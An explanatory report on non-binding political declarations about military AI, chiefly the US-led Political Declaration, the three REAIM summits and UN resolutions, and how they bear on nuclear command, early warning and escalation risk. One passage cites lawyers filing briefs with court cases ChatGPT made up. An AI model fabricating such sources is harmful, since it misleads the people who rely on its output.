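# Political declarations on responsible military AI and their bearing on nuclear risk

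## What are these declarations, and where does military AI touch nuclear risk?

Political declarations on military AI are texts in which governments publicly make legally non-binding commitments about how their armed forces will develop and use artificial intelligence. The current series began in The Hague in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Political Declaration). REAIM summits followed in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026), and the next should take place in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Over the same years, the UN General Assembly passed resolutions on military AI, and some nuclear-armed states pledged to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear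 weapons.

Most of these texts concern military AI in general, so their bearing on nuclear risk is largely indirect. An AI system that cannot launch weapons could still affect a nuclear crisis by supplying the warning or advice on which a president acts.

### Declarations, treaties, resolutions and policies

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. Their delegations negotiate the text, and each government then consents to be bound by it, usually by ratifying it after approval at home. If one party breaks the treaty, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and they can sue if a court has jurisdiction. If the breach is serious, they may also suspend their own obligations. Parties to a treaty can still disagree. The review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press'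 *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

A political declaration skips most of this. One government, or the host of a summit, prepares a draft, consults its partners and invites other states to join. Officials in the US Departments of Defense and State produced the Political Declaration with help from allies, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene worked on the declaration, and he and Jenks wrote their commentary partly to promote it. The REAIM procedure is a little more collective. At A Coruña, ministers were due to finalise the outcome document on the second day, after which the organisers would announce which states had endorsed it, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

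A state endorses a declaration by formally adding its name to the text. A state can attend a summit without endorsing the resulting text, as China did in Seoul in 2024. States can also endorse a text well after it appears. The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, and Vice President Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it.

An endorsing state that breaks its commitments incurs no legal liability. Other endorsing states can do little more than protest, question it at the next meeting or stop sharing information. Just Security reported that the Political Declaration's plenary meetings and working groups stopped after the US administration changed in 2025. The remaining endorsing states had no legal means of restarting them.

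Some of what such a text contains is still binding. Steene and Jenks point out that the Political Declaration leaves existing obligations unchanged, and that the fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict bind every state as customary law. An air force that deliberately bombs civilians breaks that law even if software chose the target and its government never endorsed a declaration.

On disarmament, the UN General Assembly can only make recommendations, even though its resolutions look more official than summit documents. Any member state may propose a draft. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, votes on it, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved two resolutions on AI on 6 November 2025. The Assembly adopted both on 1 December.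 South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored the broader one, which covers military AI as a whole, and have now brought a text on the subject to the UN three years in a row, according to the Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

In the other resolution of 2025, which deals with nuclear weapons, the Assembly "demanded" that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command systems, including those with AI in them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Despite its strong wording, the demand creates no legal duty, even for the 118 states that voted for it. A yes vote is also not quite the same as an endorsement, since a state can support a resolution without promising anything in particular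 about its own forces.

National policy is binding only within the country that issues it. A defence ministry writes it for its own staff, who answer to their superiors if they ignore it. US Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. Other governments have no say in such a rule and no claim if it is withdrawn. The Pentagon likewise needed no other government's agreement to publish its January 2026 AI strategy, which, as Just Security noted, accepts "any lawful use" as the limit on AI.

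Declarations nevertheless take effect only through national policy, when a ministry turns their principles into orders, test requirements or purchasing rules. The Political Declaration's first measure is that endorsing states should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement its principles.

States can also spend years drafting a text, and may agree on much of its wording, before they decide whether it will be binding. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty under which states have adopted protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts are also to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

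### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Public debate on military AI often centres on "killer robots", more exactly called autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike. Some of these weapons involve no AI. For example, a ship's defensive gun can use fixed rules to fire automatically at whatever its radar classes as an incoming missile.

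Most military AI is not a weapon. Steene and Jenks describe AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or generating recommendations. They count any use of that ability by armed forces as military AI, including in finance, payroll and the promotion of personnel.

In logistics, a program might use maintenance records to predict which truck engines will fail next month, then order the spare parts. In intelligence analysis, software can compare today's satellite images of an airfield with last week's and flag the aircraft that have moved. Targeting support is closer to the use of force. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System program to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. An autonomous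 vehicle might be an uncrewed boat that holds its own course and avoids obstacles. The law-journal note *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* observed that uncrewed boats, aircraft and ground vehicles have all been used in Ukraine. An uncrewed vehicle is not always autonomous, however, because a person may still be steering it remotely.

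Maven, used in this way, is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An officer who has an hour to examine two hundred recommended targets can check each one far less carefully than an officer who has an hour to examine one, though a person formally approves the strike in both cases. Decision support is probably the more important category for nuclear weapons, because governments that would never let a machine order a launch may be willing to let one summarise the evidence.

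### The nuclear chain: detect, assess, decide, transmit

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Each nuclear-armed state organizes its NC3 differently and keeps much of it secret, but a simplified version has four steps.

The chain starts with detecting a possible attack. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. AI could help by separating real launches from background noise, or by searching more data than a human crew can. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network compared American, Chinese and Russian writing on the subject and found interest in better early warning in all three countries. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), reprints her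 comparison. It covers what official and expert sources emphasise, which is weaker evidence than knowing what the three states have installed.

Next, officers judge whether the signal indicates an attack and, if so, who launched it and where it is heading. AI could merge reports from many sensors and estimate how likely each explanation is. ORF suggests that more accurate processing could reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch, but warns that shorter decision times could make misperception more likely.

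Then a leader decides, usually with advisers and prepared options. Decision-support systems could draft those options, predict how an adversary would respond or help plan retaliation, a use that Saltini found in Russian sources. Pledges of human control apply most directly at this step. Human control requires that people make a decision, or can effectively direct and stop it, although texts differ on which decisions they cover. India's delegate gave a narrow version in October 2026, when he told a UN meeting that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

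Finally, the system transmits the order, with codes that prove it is genuine, to the crews of submarines, missile silos and bombers. AI could reroute messages around damaged communication links or monitor the network for intruders. Saltini found that American sources stress the resilience of the whole NC3 architecture. She treats targeting as a separate function. It does not fit into a single stage of the chain, since military planners choose many targets long before a crisis, and guidance continues after launch.

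A pledge that covers only the third step leaves out detection and assessment. If software wrongly reports an attack during either of those steps, the leader keeps full authority to decide but does so on false information. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said of AI's gradual spread into early warning and reconnaissance that it is hard to tell "at which point we're actually really losing control", as ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

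### Nuclear-adjacent settings

In a nuclear-adjacent setting, AI can affect whether nuclear weapons are used but does not launch them. Such settings include early warning and advice to leaders, which are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and conventional operations near nuclear forces, which are not. The term is a working description that carries no legal rights or duties, and two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a particular radar network qualifies.

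The use of AI in conventional operations affects nuclear risk mainly through entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, communications, bases or platforms, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. For example, an AI targeting program might recommend a strike on a mobile launcher whose missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The attacker may consider the launcher just another conventional target, while the defender may read the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. This could happen without any AI in NC3, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent it.

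General declarations on military AI cover programs that could affect nuclear risk, but mostly don't distinguish them from the many less dangerous ones. The 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems applies to all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), not only the launch decision, but it does not cover conventional targeting.

Confidence-building measures are an older set of tools for this sort of danger. They are steps, such as notifications, information exchanges and agreed procedures, that make a state less likely to misread another's actions. For example, a government might announce a missile test in advance so that its rival's radar crews do not mistake it for an attack. Declarations on military AI mainly concern how a state manages its own forces, while confidence-building measures concern what its rival can see and expect, though the two can overlap. According to Klare,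 UN members considered information exchanges among other non-binding measures when they met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI.

### Changed behaviour and lower risk

Declarations reduce nuclear risk only if their norms change what states do and those changes make nuclear use less likely.

A state might carry out every commitment faithfully and improve the testing of its payroll and logistics software without affecting nuclear risk. It might also adopt a rule that makes nuclear war less likely, such as a strict check on automated warnings, for reasons unrelated to any declaration. A close match between a declaration and a state's practice is by itself little evidence that the declaration changed the practice. Steene and Jenks explain that the Political Declaration's paragraph on unintended bias is based on an ethical principle that the US Defense Department already had. The United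 States could satisfy that paragraph without changing its policy.

Researchers can test whether norms change behaviour by comparing directives, budgets and test requirements from before and after a state endorses a declaration, where governments publish them. Nuclear risk is much harder to measure. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have to work from near-accidents, war games and arguments about how a crisis might unfold. Even with firm evidence that armed forces had changed their practices, they would still have to argue separately for any effect on nuclear risk.

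### Timeline, February 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | Launch of the Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, The Hague |
| 1 November 2023 | Announcement of 32 endorsing states |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear use, Lima |
| December 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on military AI |
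| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly resolutions 80/23 (AI in NC3) and 80/58 (military AI) |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña |
| May 2026 | End of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference |
| 15–17 June 2026 | UN informal exchange on military AI, Geneva |
| 21 November 2026 | End of the conventional weapons review conference, Geneva |

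## What does the US-led Political Declaration ask of states?

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, dated November 2023, sets out ten measures, A to J, that armed forces should apply when they develop, deploy or use AI. The US State Department released an earlier version in February 2023 with twelve practices, including one on nuclear weapons that is not in the final text.

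### Origins in Pentagon policy

Most of the wording comes from the US Department of Defense. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), according to the law-journal note *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Four of them clearly correspond to measures in the Declaration: equity to D on bias, traceability to F on records, reliability to H and I on defined uses and testing, and governability to J on failures. NATO adopted similar principles in 2021, so its members had already accepted much of the content.

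The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Declaration's launch in The Hague. The directive's requirements are meant to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful, especially failures that could cause unintended attacks. The Declaration has the same aim, and its measure C on senior oversight resembles the directive's two reviews. But because the Declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons, its drafters had to use much more general language than the directive, which governs weapons.

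The declaration "builds on" more than a decade of Defense Department policy, the Pentagon's policy chief, Sasha Baker, said in remarks Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The United States was therefore asking other states to adopt practices it said it already followed.

Critics faulted the February version from opposite sides. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons thought it far too weak. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty on AWS builds* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions. Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) called the text a useful start, but warned Washington against accepting limits that the law does not require, because they could hamper American commanders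 against an enemy that ignored such limits.

### The ten measures, applied to a drone detector

The Declaration's ten measures use "should", although a closing section adds that endorsing states "will" implement them. The word "must" occurs only twice in the Declaration, both times about complying with existing international law. Six of the measures include "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides for itself what the word means.

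Suppose an endorsing state buys a system to protect an air base against small drones. Radar and cameras feed software that labels each flying object as a bird, a civilian drone or a hostile drone. The software alerts an operator, who can jam the object or fire a gun at it.

To meet measure A, on adopting the Declaration's principles, the defence ministry would have to ensure that the office buying the detector applies the other nine measures.

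Measure B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep the use of AI lawful. Ministry lawyers might ask whether the crew can tell a farmer's drone from a military one before firing, and where the gun's rounds will land. Steene and Jenks also count training and procedures for reporting violations as possible steps. Mike Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict whose comments Duke University published, worried that states would think all of this optional. He pointed out that they are already legally obliged to review new weapons, regardless of the non-binding declaration. Under Measure B, states should also consider how AI could better protect civilians, so the ministry might look at passing the detector's warnings to the town next to the base.

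Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The ministry would need a list of the uses that qualify, an official with the power to refuse a project, and fixed points at which that official decides. The Declaration does not define "high-consequence". A detector that only sounds an alarm might not qualify, while one that helps an operator aim a gun almost certainly would. An unarmed detector at a base for nuclear-capable bombers is a harder case, because a false report of a mass drone attack during a crisis could alarm people far beyond the base. Steene and Jenks note that the measure applies to development and deployment but not to use. Measure C therefore does not require an official who approves the detector in peacetime to review it when war seems close.

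Measure D asks for "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". The ministry would check which recordings the supplier used to train the software. If nearly all of them show military drones, the detector may mistake a crop-sprayer for an attacker. Steene and Jenks explain that the drafters wrote "minimize" because nobody can eliminate bias. They wrote "unintended" because some bias is deliberate, as when a service short of air defence officers uses promotion software that favours them.

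Measure E asks for "appropriate care", which could apply to the engineers who train the software, the officers who install it and the operators who use it. Steene and Jenks point to Pentagon guidance from 2022, which asks staff to consider risks from the start of a project and reduce them while still developing AI at the pace that defence strategy needs. Measure E is the vaguest of the ten measures, and a ministry seems unlikely to admit failing to meet it.

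Under Measure F, which is more concrete, a state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind a system. The ministry would need to require this in the purchase contract, because suppliers often prefer to keep their training data secret. If the detector mistook a flock of geese for an attack, air force engineers could then trace the error. Steene and Jenks stress that the measure gives outsiders no such access. If the gun hit a neighbouring state's aircraft by mistake, that state could not use the Declaration to obtain the records.

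Measure G deals with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. If the detector's first two hundred alerts are all correct, its operators will be tempted to stop looking at the camera picture before they fire. Instructors could insert false alerts into exercises and show crews the weather in which the software performs badly. Steene and Jenks expect this understanding to reduce over-trust, and it probably would to some extent. But an operator with eight seconds to react may still fire without checking, even after learning about automation bias. The measure covers only training, not staffing, time pressure or screen design.

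To meet measure H, on "explicit, well-defined uses", the ministry would write down what the detector is for, perhaps spotting drones of under 25 kilograms within five kilometres of an air base. Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said this sounds basic but is easy to get wrong. Her example, in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push for safer military AI* (2024), was the lawyers who filed briefs citing cases ChatGPT had made up. Uses can also change gradually. Someone might connect the detector to the national air-defence network because the extra data seem useful. A year later, officers in the capital might treat its alerts as warnings of a general air attack, although nobody designed or tested it for that purpose.

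Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout a system's life. Assurance is the evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Suppose the software mistakes one bird in a thousand for a hostile drone, and 5,000 birds cross the base each day. The crew will get five false alarms a day, or about 150 a month. If a real hostile drone appears once a month, fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine, even though the supplier's claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy on birds is true. A month of testing at the base during the migration season would probably reveal this problem, which a laboratory test with equal numbers of birds and drones would not.

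The Declaration sets no acceptable error rate and does not require an independent tester. Steene and Jenks defend the flexible wording, arguing that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. This is reasonable, since payroll software does not need the same tests as a missile-defence system. But the wording would also let a ministry in a hurry decide that two weeks of trials are enough. The Declaration also asks states to make sure that software that keeps learning in service has not lost any of its critical safety features to degradation. An air force might do this by repeating the original tests every few months.

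Measure J, which covers system failures, matters most for escalation. Under it, states should have "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the detector, disengaging could mean cutting its link to the gun while leaving the screens on, and deactivating could mean shutting everything down. The ministry might also add a monitor that compares the software's alerts with the raw radar data and blocks the gun if alerts jump from five a day to five hundred in a minute.

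A real mass attack would also produce a flood of alerts, though, and a crew that switches the system off at that moment may lose the base. The ministry has to decide beforehand who may switch it off and on what evidence, and the Declaration offers no guidance on either. Steene and Jenks note that a safeguard can itself be automatic, like the AI-enabled monitoring on space-launch rockets, which can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could. An automatic shutdown would be much riskier in an early-warning system, because it could leave a government without information during a crisis.

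None of the ten measures requires a state to tell another government that a system has failed. The closest commitment, in the closing section, is to release "appropriate information" about how the state is implementing the measures. In that section, states also commit to carry out the measures, support related efforts, keep talking to the other endorsing states, refine the measures and promote them elsewhere.

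Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI*, classes the Declaration as a confidence-building measure. She argues that it clarifies states' intentions and encourages them to field systems that are less likely to malfunction. Better testing could prevent some accidents that a rival might misread. The argument about intentions is weaker, because a rival worried about a particular system would want to know how it works, and a state can honour every commitment in the Declaration without revealing that.

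### What changed between February and November 2023

The United States released the February version alone and had not announced any other endorsing state by late October, according to the law-journal note. The revised text is dated 9 November 2023 in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), about a week after Vice President Harris announced the first group of endorsing states. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the changes to negotiations over wording as other governments joined.

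The table compares the November measures with the February list, as reprinted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | No provision |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" so that use will "only" be lawful | "Appropriate steps" so that use will be lawful |
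| Senior oversight | "All" AI with high-consequence applications | "All" removed; "effectively and appropriately" added |
| Care | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Military organisations adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Records | Auditable | Transparent to and auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
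| Automation bias | No provision | Training to reduce it |
| Deactivation | States build the ability into their systems | One example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
| Exports | A topic for further discussion | No provision |

The preamble also became broader. The February version (U.S. Department of State, 2023) required compliance with international humanitarian law in armed conflict. The November version requires every military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, including in peacetime.

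Depp regards the changes, apart from the nuclear deletion, as improvements or as very minor. The new language on automation bias and transparency supports him, but the change on deactivation looks like a loss. In February, states were to design military AI so that they could switch it off, whereas since November they may choose another safeguard instead. A scheduling program may not need an off switch, but a weapon usually does. The November version also dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", although Directive 3000.09 has used it since 2012 for decisions to use force. Depp is wrong on a minor point, that the new version dropped the commitment to further discussion. The commitment moved to the closing section and lost only its sentence on exports.

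The most important loss was the sentence on nuclear weapons, which asked states to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on their use. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had described it as a "cardinal proposal" of the February text. Because it included "informing", the sentence would presumably have covered the officers and software that detect and assess a possible attack, as well as the leader who decides.

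Depp reports that many of the states joining the Declaration were reluctant to accept the sentence because they thought agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimise the weapons themselves. He does not name these states, but the explanation is plausible, since endorsers such as Austria and New Zealand also belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Yet many governments without nuclear weapons can accept this kind of language in another setting, since at least 109 of them voted in 2025 for the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Steene and Jenks comment on every measure in the final version but do not mention the deletion, so there is no public explanation from a drafter to compare with Depp's.

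Duke University asked whether the sentence, by requiring human control only for nuclear weapons, might imply that other weapons did not need it. Duke suggested that the drafters may have wanted to rule out "dead hand" devices, which would launch a retaliatory strike without a human order.

Depp notes that American policy did not change, because the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar commitment. The ten measures cover all military AI, so they still apply to early-warning software. States should therefore test that software and train its operators, but no measure now requires them to keep a person involved in nuclear decisions.

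### Meetings in 2024 and silence since

The drafters planned a permanent series of meetings. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’ for military use* (2024) describes annual plenaries hosted by different endorsing states. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops and war games, then report to the next one, which would record the lessons and set the following year's agenda.

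The first plenary took place near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 representatives of 60 countries, in person or online, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. Fourteen of the countries were observers that had not endorsed the declaration. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, among others, explained how they were turning the measures into national policy. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, public online guidance that other ministries could copy.

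Breaking Defense reported that three working groups divided up measures B to J. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal led work on training, records and appropriate care, and Austria led work on legal review, senior oversight and bias. Stewart valued the closed meetings because governments could discuss their difficulties privately. Because the meetings were closed, however, outsiders can't tell how much the groups achieved.

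The delegates planned to meet again in 2025 but had not yet chosen a location. Web and news searches found no record of a second plenary or later working-group meetings, which is consistent with Just Security's report that both stopped after the US administration changed. UN Web TV has an undated recording of a side event at which speakers were to explain how endorsing states were implementing the measures. The recording could date from before or after January 2025, so it is weak evidence that the work continued.

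American policy has moved away from the ideas behind the Declaration. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has a section on "responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A month later, the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña summit text, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

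The other endorsing states could have continued without the United States. The Declaration names no secretariat, host or timetable, and the plenary was originally meant to move from country to country. Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and Austria already had leading roles in the working groups, but there is no public sign that any of them has called a meeting.

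## What did the three REAIM summits agree?

The November 2023 version of the Political Declaration omitted the earlier sentence on nuclear weapons. Ten months later, the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, included that sentence almost word for word in its Blueprint for Action. The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, ended with a more practical document, the Pathways to Action, which does not contain the word "nuclear".

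REAIM summits are more open than the meetings held under the Political Declaration. Companies, universities and campaign groups attend alongside governments, and the hosts invite all of them to support the outcome document, although only defence ministries could carry out most of it.

### The Hague, 2023: the Call to Action

About 2,000 delegates attended the first summit, which the Netherlands organised and South Korea co-hosted (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) contains 25 points, seven of which begin "We recognise". In one of these, endorsing states recognise that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the implications of AI for armed forces.

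The Call was new mainly in covering military AI of every kind. Earlier international efforts had mostly dealt with civilian AI or with autonomous weapons, as GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) points out. Fifty-eight states endorsed the Call.

According to point 8 of the Call to Action, an armed force that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind its rivals, while one that adopts it without enough research and testing may cause harm by accident. The document offers no way to weigh these risks against each other. Point 12 is more useful than it looks, because in it states stress human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The Political Declaration's measure on automation bias does not account for these limitations.

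An outsider could reliably check compliance with only one of the Call's 25 points. In point 19, the endorsers invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles for military AI, and an outsider can see whether a government has published such a document. However, the Call sets no deadline and doesn't specify any minimum content.

The word "weapon" does not appear in the Call, so it names neither autonomous nor nuclear weapons, and it does not mention legal reviews of new weapons. On testing, states acknowledge only that too little may cause harm. The closest the Call comes to nuclear risk is in the preamble, which mentions worldwide concern about "unintended escalation". In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, Teeratanabodee (2023) judged the Call a significant international effort with several limitations. That seems fair for a text that, according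 to the Dutch government, was meant to move the subject up the political agenda.

### Seoul, 2024: the Blueprint for Action

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), issued in September 2024, has 20 points in three parts, covering the impact of AI on international peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and future governance. ThePrint quoted a participant who said that the previous year had been about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now getting "more towards action", including by laying out what kind of risk assessments states should make.

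States endorsing the Blueprint commit only to "engaging in further discussions" on testing, verification and national oversight. A state could arguably keep that commitment by discussing testing without ever doing any.

The Blueprint is weaker on data than the Call to Action. States agreed in The Hague that armed forces should have adequate controls on data quality from the early design phase, but in Seoul they acknowledged only that they needed to discuss such controls further. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, nevertheless identified data governance as one of three points that could help to develop norms, along with legal reviews and human control over nuclear weapons.

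The part on peace and security adds the most. Endorsing states recognise that military AI could contribute to an arms race, cause miscalculation or escalation, and lower the threshold for conflict. They list five applications that may deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The list is illustrative, but it is surprising that it omits missile early warning, where an error could do great damage.

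The Blueprint is also firmer than the Call on the role of people. It says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that states should maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. Responsibility and control are separate requirements. A commander may be fully responsible for a strike he had no practical chance of stopping, for example if software recommended forty targets in a minute and he approved them as a batch. Investigators could use a rule on responsibility to decide whom to blame afterwards, while a rule on control would require the armed force to give him enough time and information before the strike.

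Little in the Blueprint is concrete enough to check. It repeats the point about national strategies and, in point 11, encourages legal review procedures, confidence-building measures and exchanges of information, without specifying any. According to ThePrint, South Korean officials told reporters that the Blueprint shared much of its content with the Political Declaration. That is largely true, but the two documents differ on nuclear weapons.

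### The scope of the Seoul sentence on nuclear weapons

Point 5 of the Blueprint begins with the need to prevent AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. It then calls it "especially crucial" that people keep control of and stay involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". France, Britain and the United States had used very similar words about their own forces in a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025).

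In the Seoul wording, as in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration, "informing" covers detecting and assessing a possible attack. "Executing" covers transmitting an order and launching the weapons. The wording is therefore broader than a promise that a president or prime minister will make the final decision.

The scope of the Blueprint's wording on human involvement depends on the word "critical", which the text does not define. Suppose that software removes reflections of sunlight from satellite images before any officer sees them. One government could call this routine filtering, while another could call it critical because officers would not see a real launch that the software had removed by mistake. The text also sets no minimum for "involvement", which could mean anything from a full independent check to one officer watching a screen.

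"Employment" means the use of nuclear weapons, so the sentence doesn't cover conventional strikes near nuclear forces. The 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command systems doesn't cover them either.

The closing words of point 5 preserve "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". They probably made the sentence easier to accept for governments worried, as Depp described, that rules for nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Just Security reported that China still refused to endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of the language on nuclear decisions.

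### The Global Commission and its 2025 report

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit to clarify what military AI is and advise on how states could govern it. Byung-se Yun chaired the commission, whose 17 members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. From July 2024 the commission met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. The commissioners wrote their September 2025 report in their own names, so it does not commit any government.

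The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keep checking compliance until they retire the system. A soldier who receives a finished system can seldom fix a serious flaw in it, so somebody has to find the flaw earlier.

GC REAIM makes five core recommendations:

- Base the development and use of military AI on international law and ethical principles, translated into technical and operational guidelines.
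- Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
- Adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life, with training and rigorous testing.
- Establish a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society, for which a yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point.
- Create a central network of experts to help states that have less knowledge of the subject.

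The nuclear recommendation is stricter in legal form than the Seoul sentence but narrower in scope. It covers the decision to authorise use, not the actions that inform or execute it. UNODA (2025), the UN disarmament office, said the report emphasised the need to prevent the integration of AI into nuclear decision-making, which is much more than this recommendation would require.

The commissioners are also unclear about the legal form of the commitment. Just below the words "legally binding", they write that states should pursue it through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A national policy creates no duty towards other states, and most of the existing commitments that the report cites in support are political statements rather than treaties.

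The more detailed recommendations would change the daily work of a defence ministry. GC REAIM wants audit trails that record when people intervened, the model's settings, its training data, every software patch and its outputs. Engineers could then find out which software version made an error and whether the operator had tried to overrule it. GC REAIM also recommends that armed forces have procedures for reporting malfunctions, both as they happen and afterwards, and that they test AI as thoroughly as other safety-critical systems. Systems that learn in service should be validated again after significant updates.

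The commission was more cautious than the summit texts about the benefits of AI. The Blueprint and the Pathways both say that military AI can help to protect civilians better, but the commission found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets in armed conflict reduces harm to civilians.

### A Coruña, 2026: the Pathways to Action

REAIM presents the 28-paragraph Pathways to Action as a step towards "operationalization" of the principles from The Hague and Seoul. Nine paragraphs cover national measures, including a structured training phase before people use a system in operations, testing requirements in purchasing rules, audit trails, incident reporting and legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. States should also tie each system to the defined uses for which they have tested it. The document is the first of the three to mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence,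 as examples of advances that might outpace methods for assuring safety.

Some of this is concrete enough to check. Paragraph 21 encourages each state to designate a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and outsiders could ask who holds that role. They could also look in published purchasing rules for testing requirements. Audit trails would be much harder to verify, because an armed force would keep them secret.

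Many of the measures, however, are weakly worded. States should "encourage" the designation of a focal point, "promote" testing and "consider" risk assessments before deployment. A ministry could consider an assessment for the drone detector, decide that it had no time, and still comply with the paragraph. The Pathways contains no deadlines, and nobody is responsible for collecting progress reports.

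The text is more detailed than the Blueprint on human involvement, but less demanding. Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement should take account of the risks, the function, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The text omits the phrase "human control" and the Blueprint's reference to control over the use of force.

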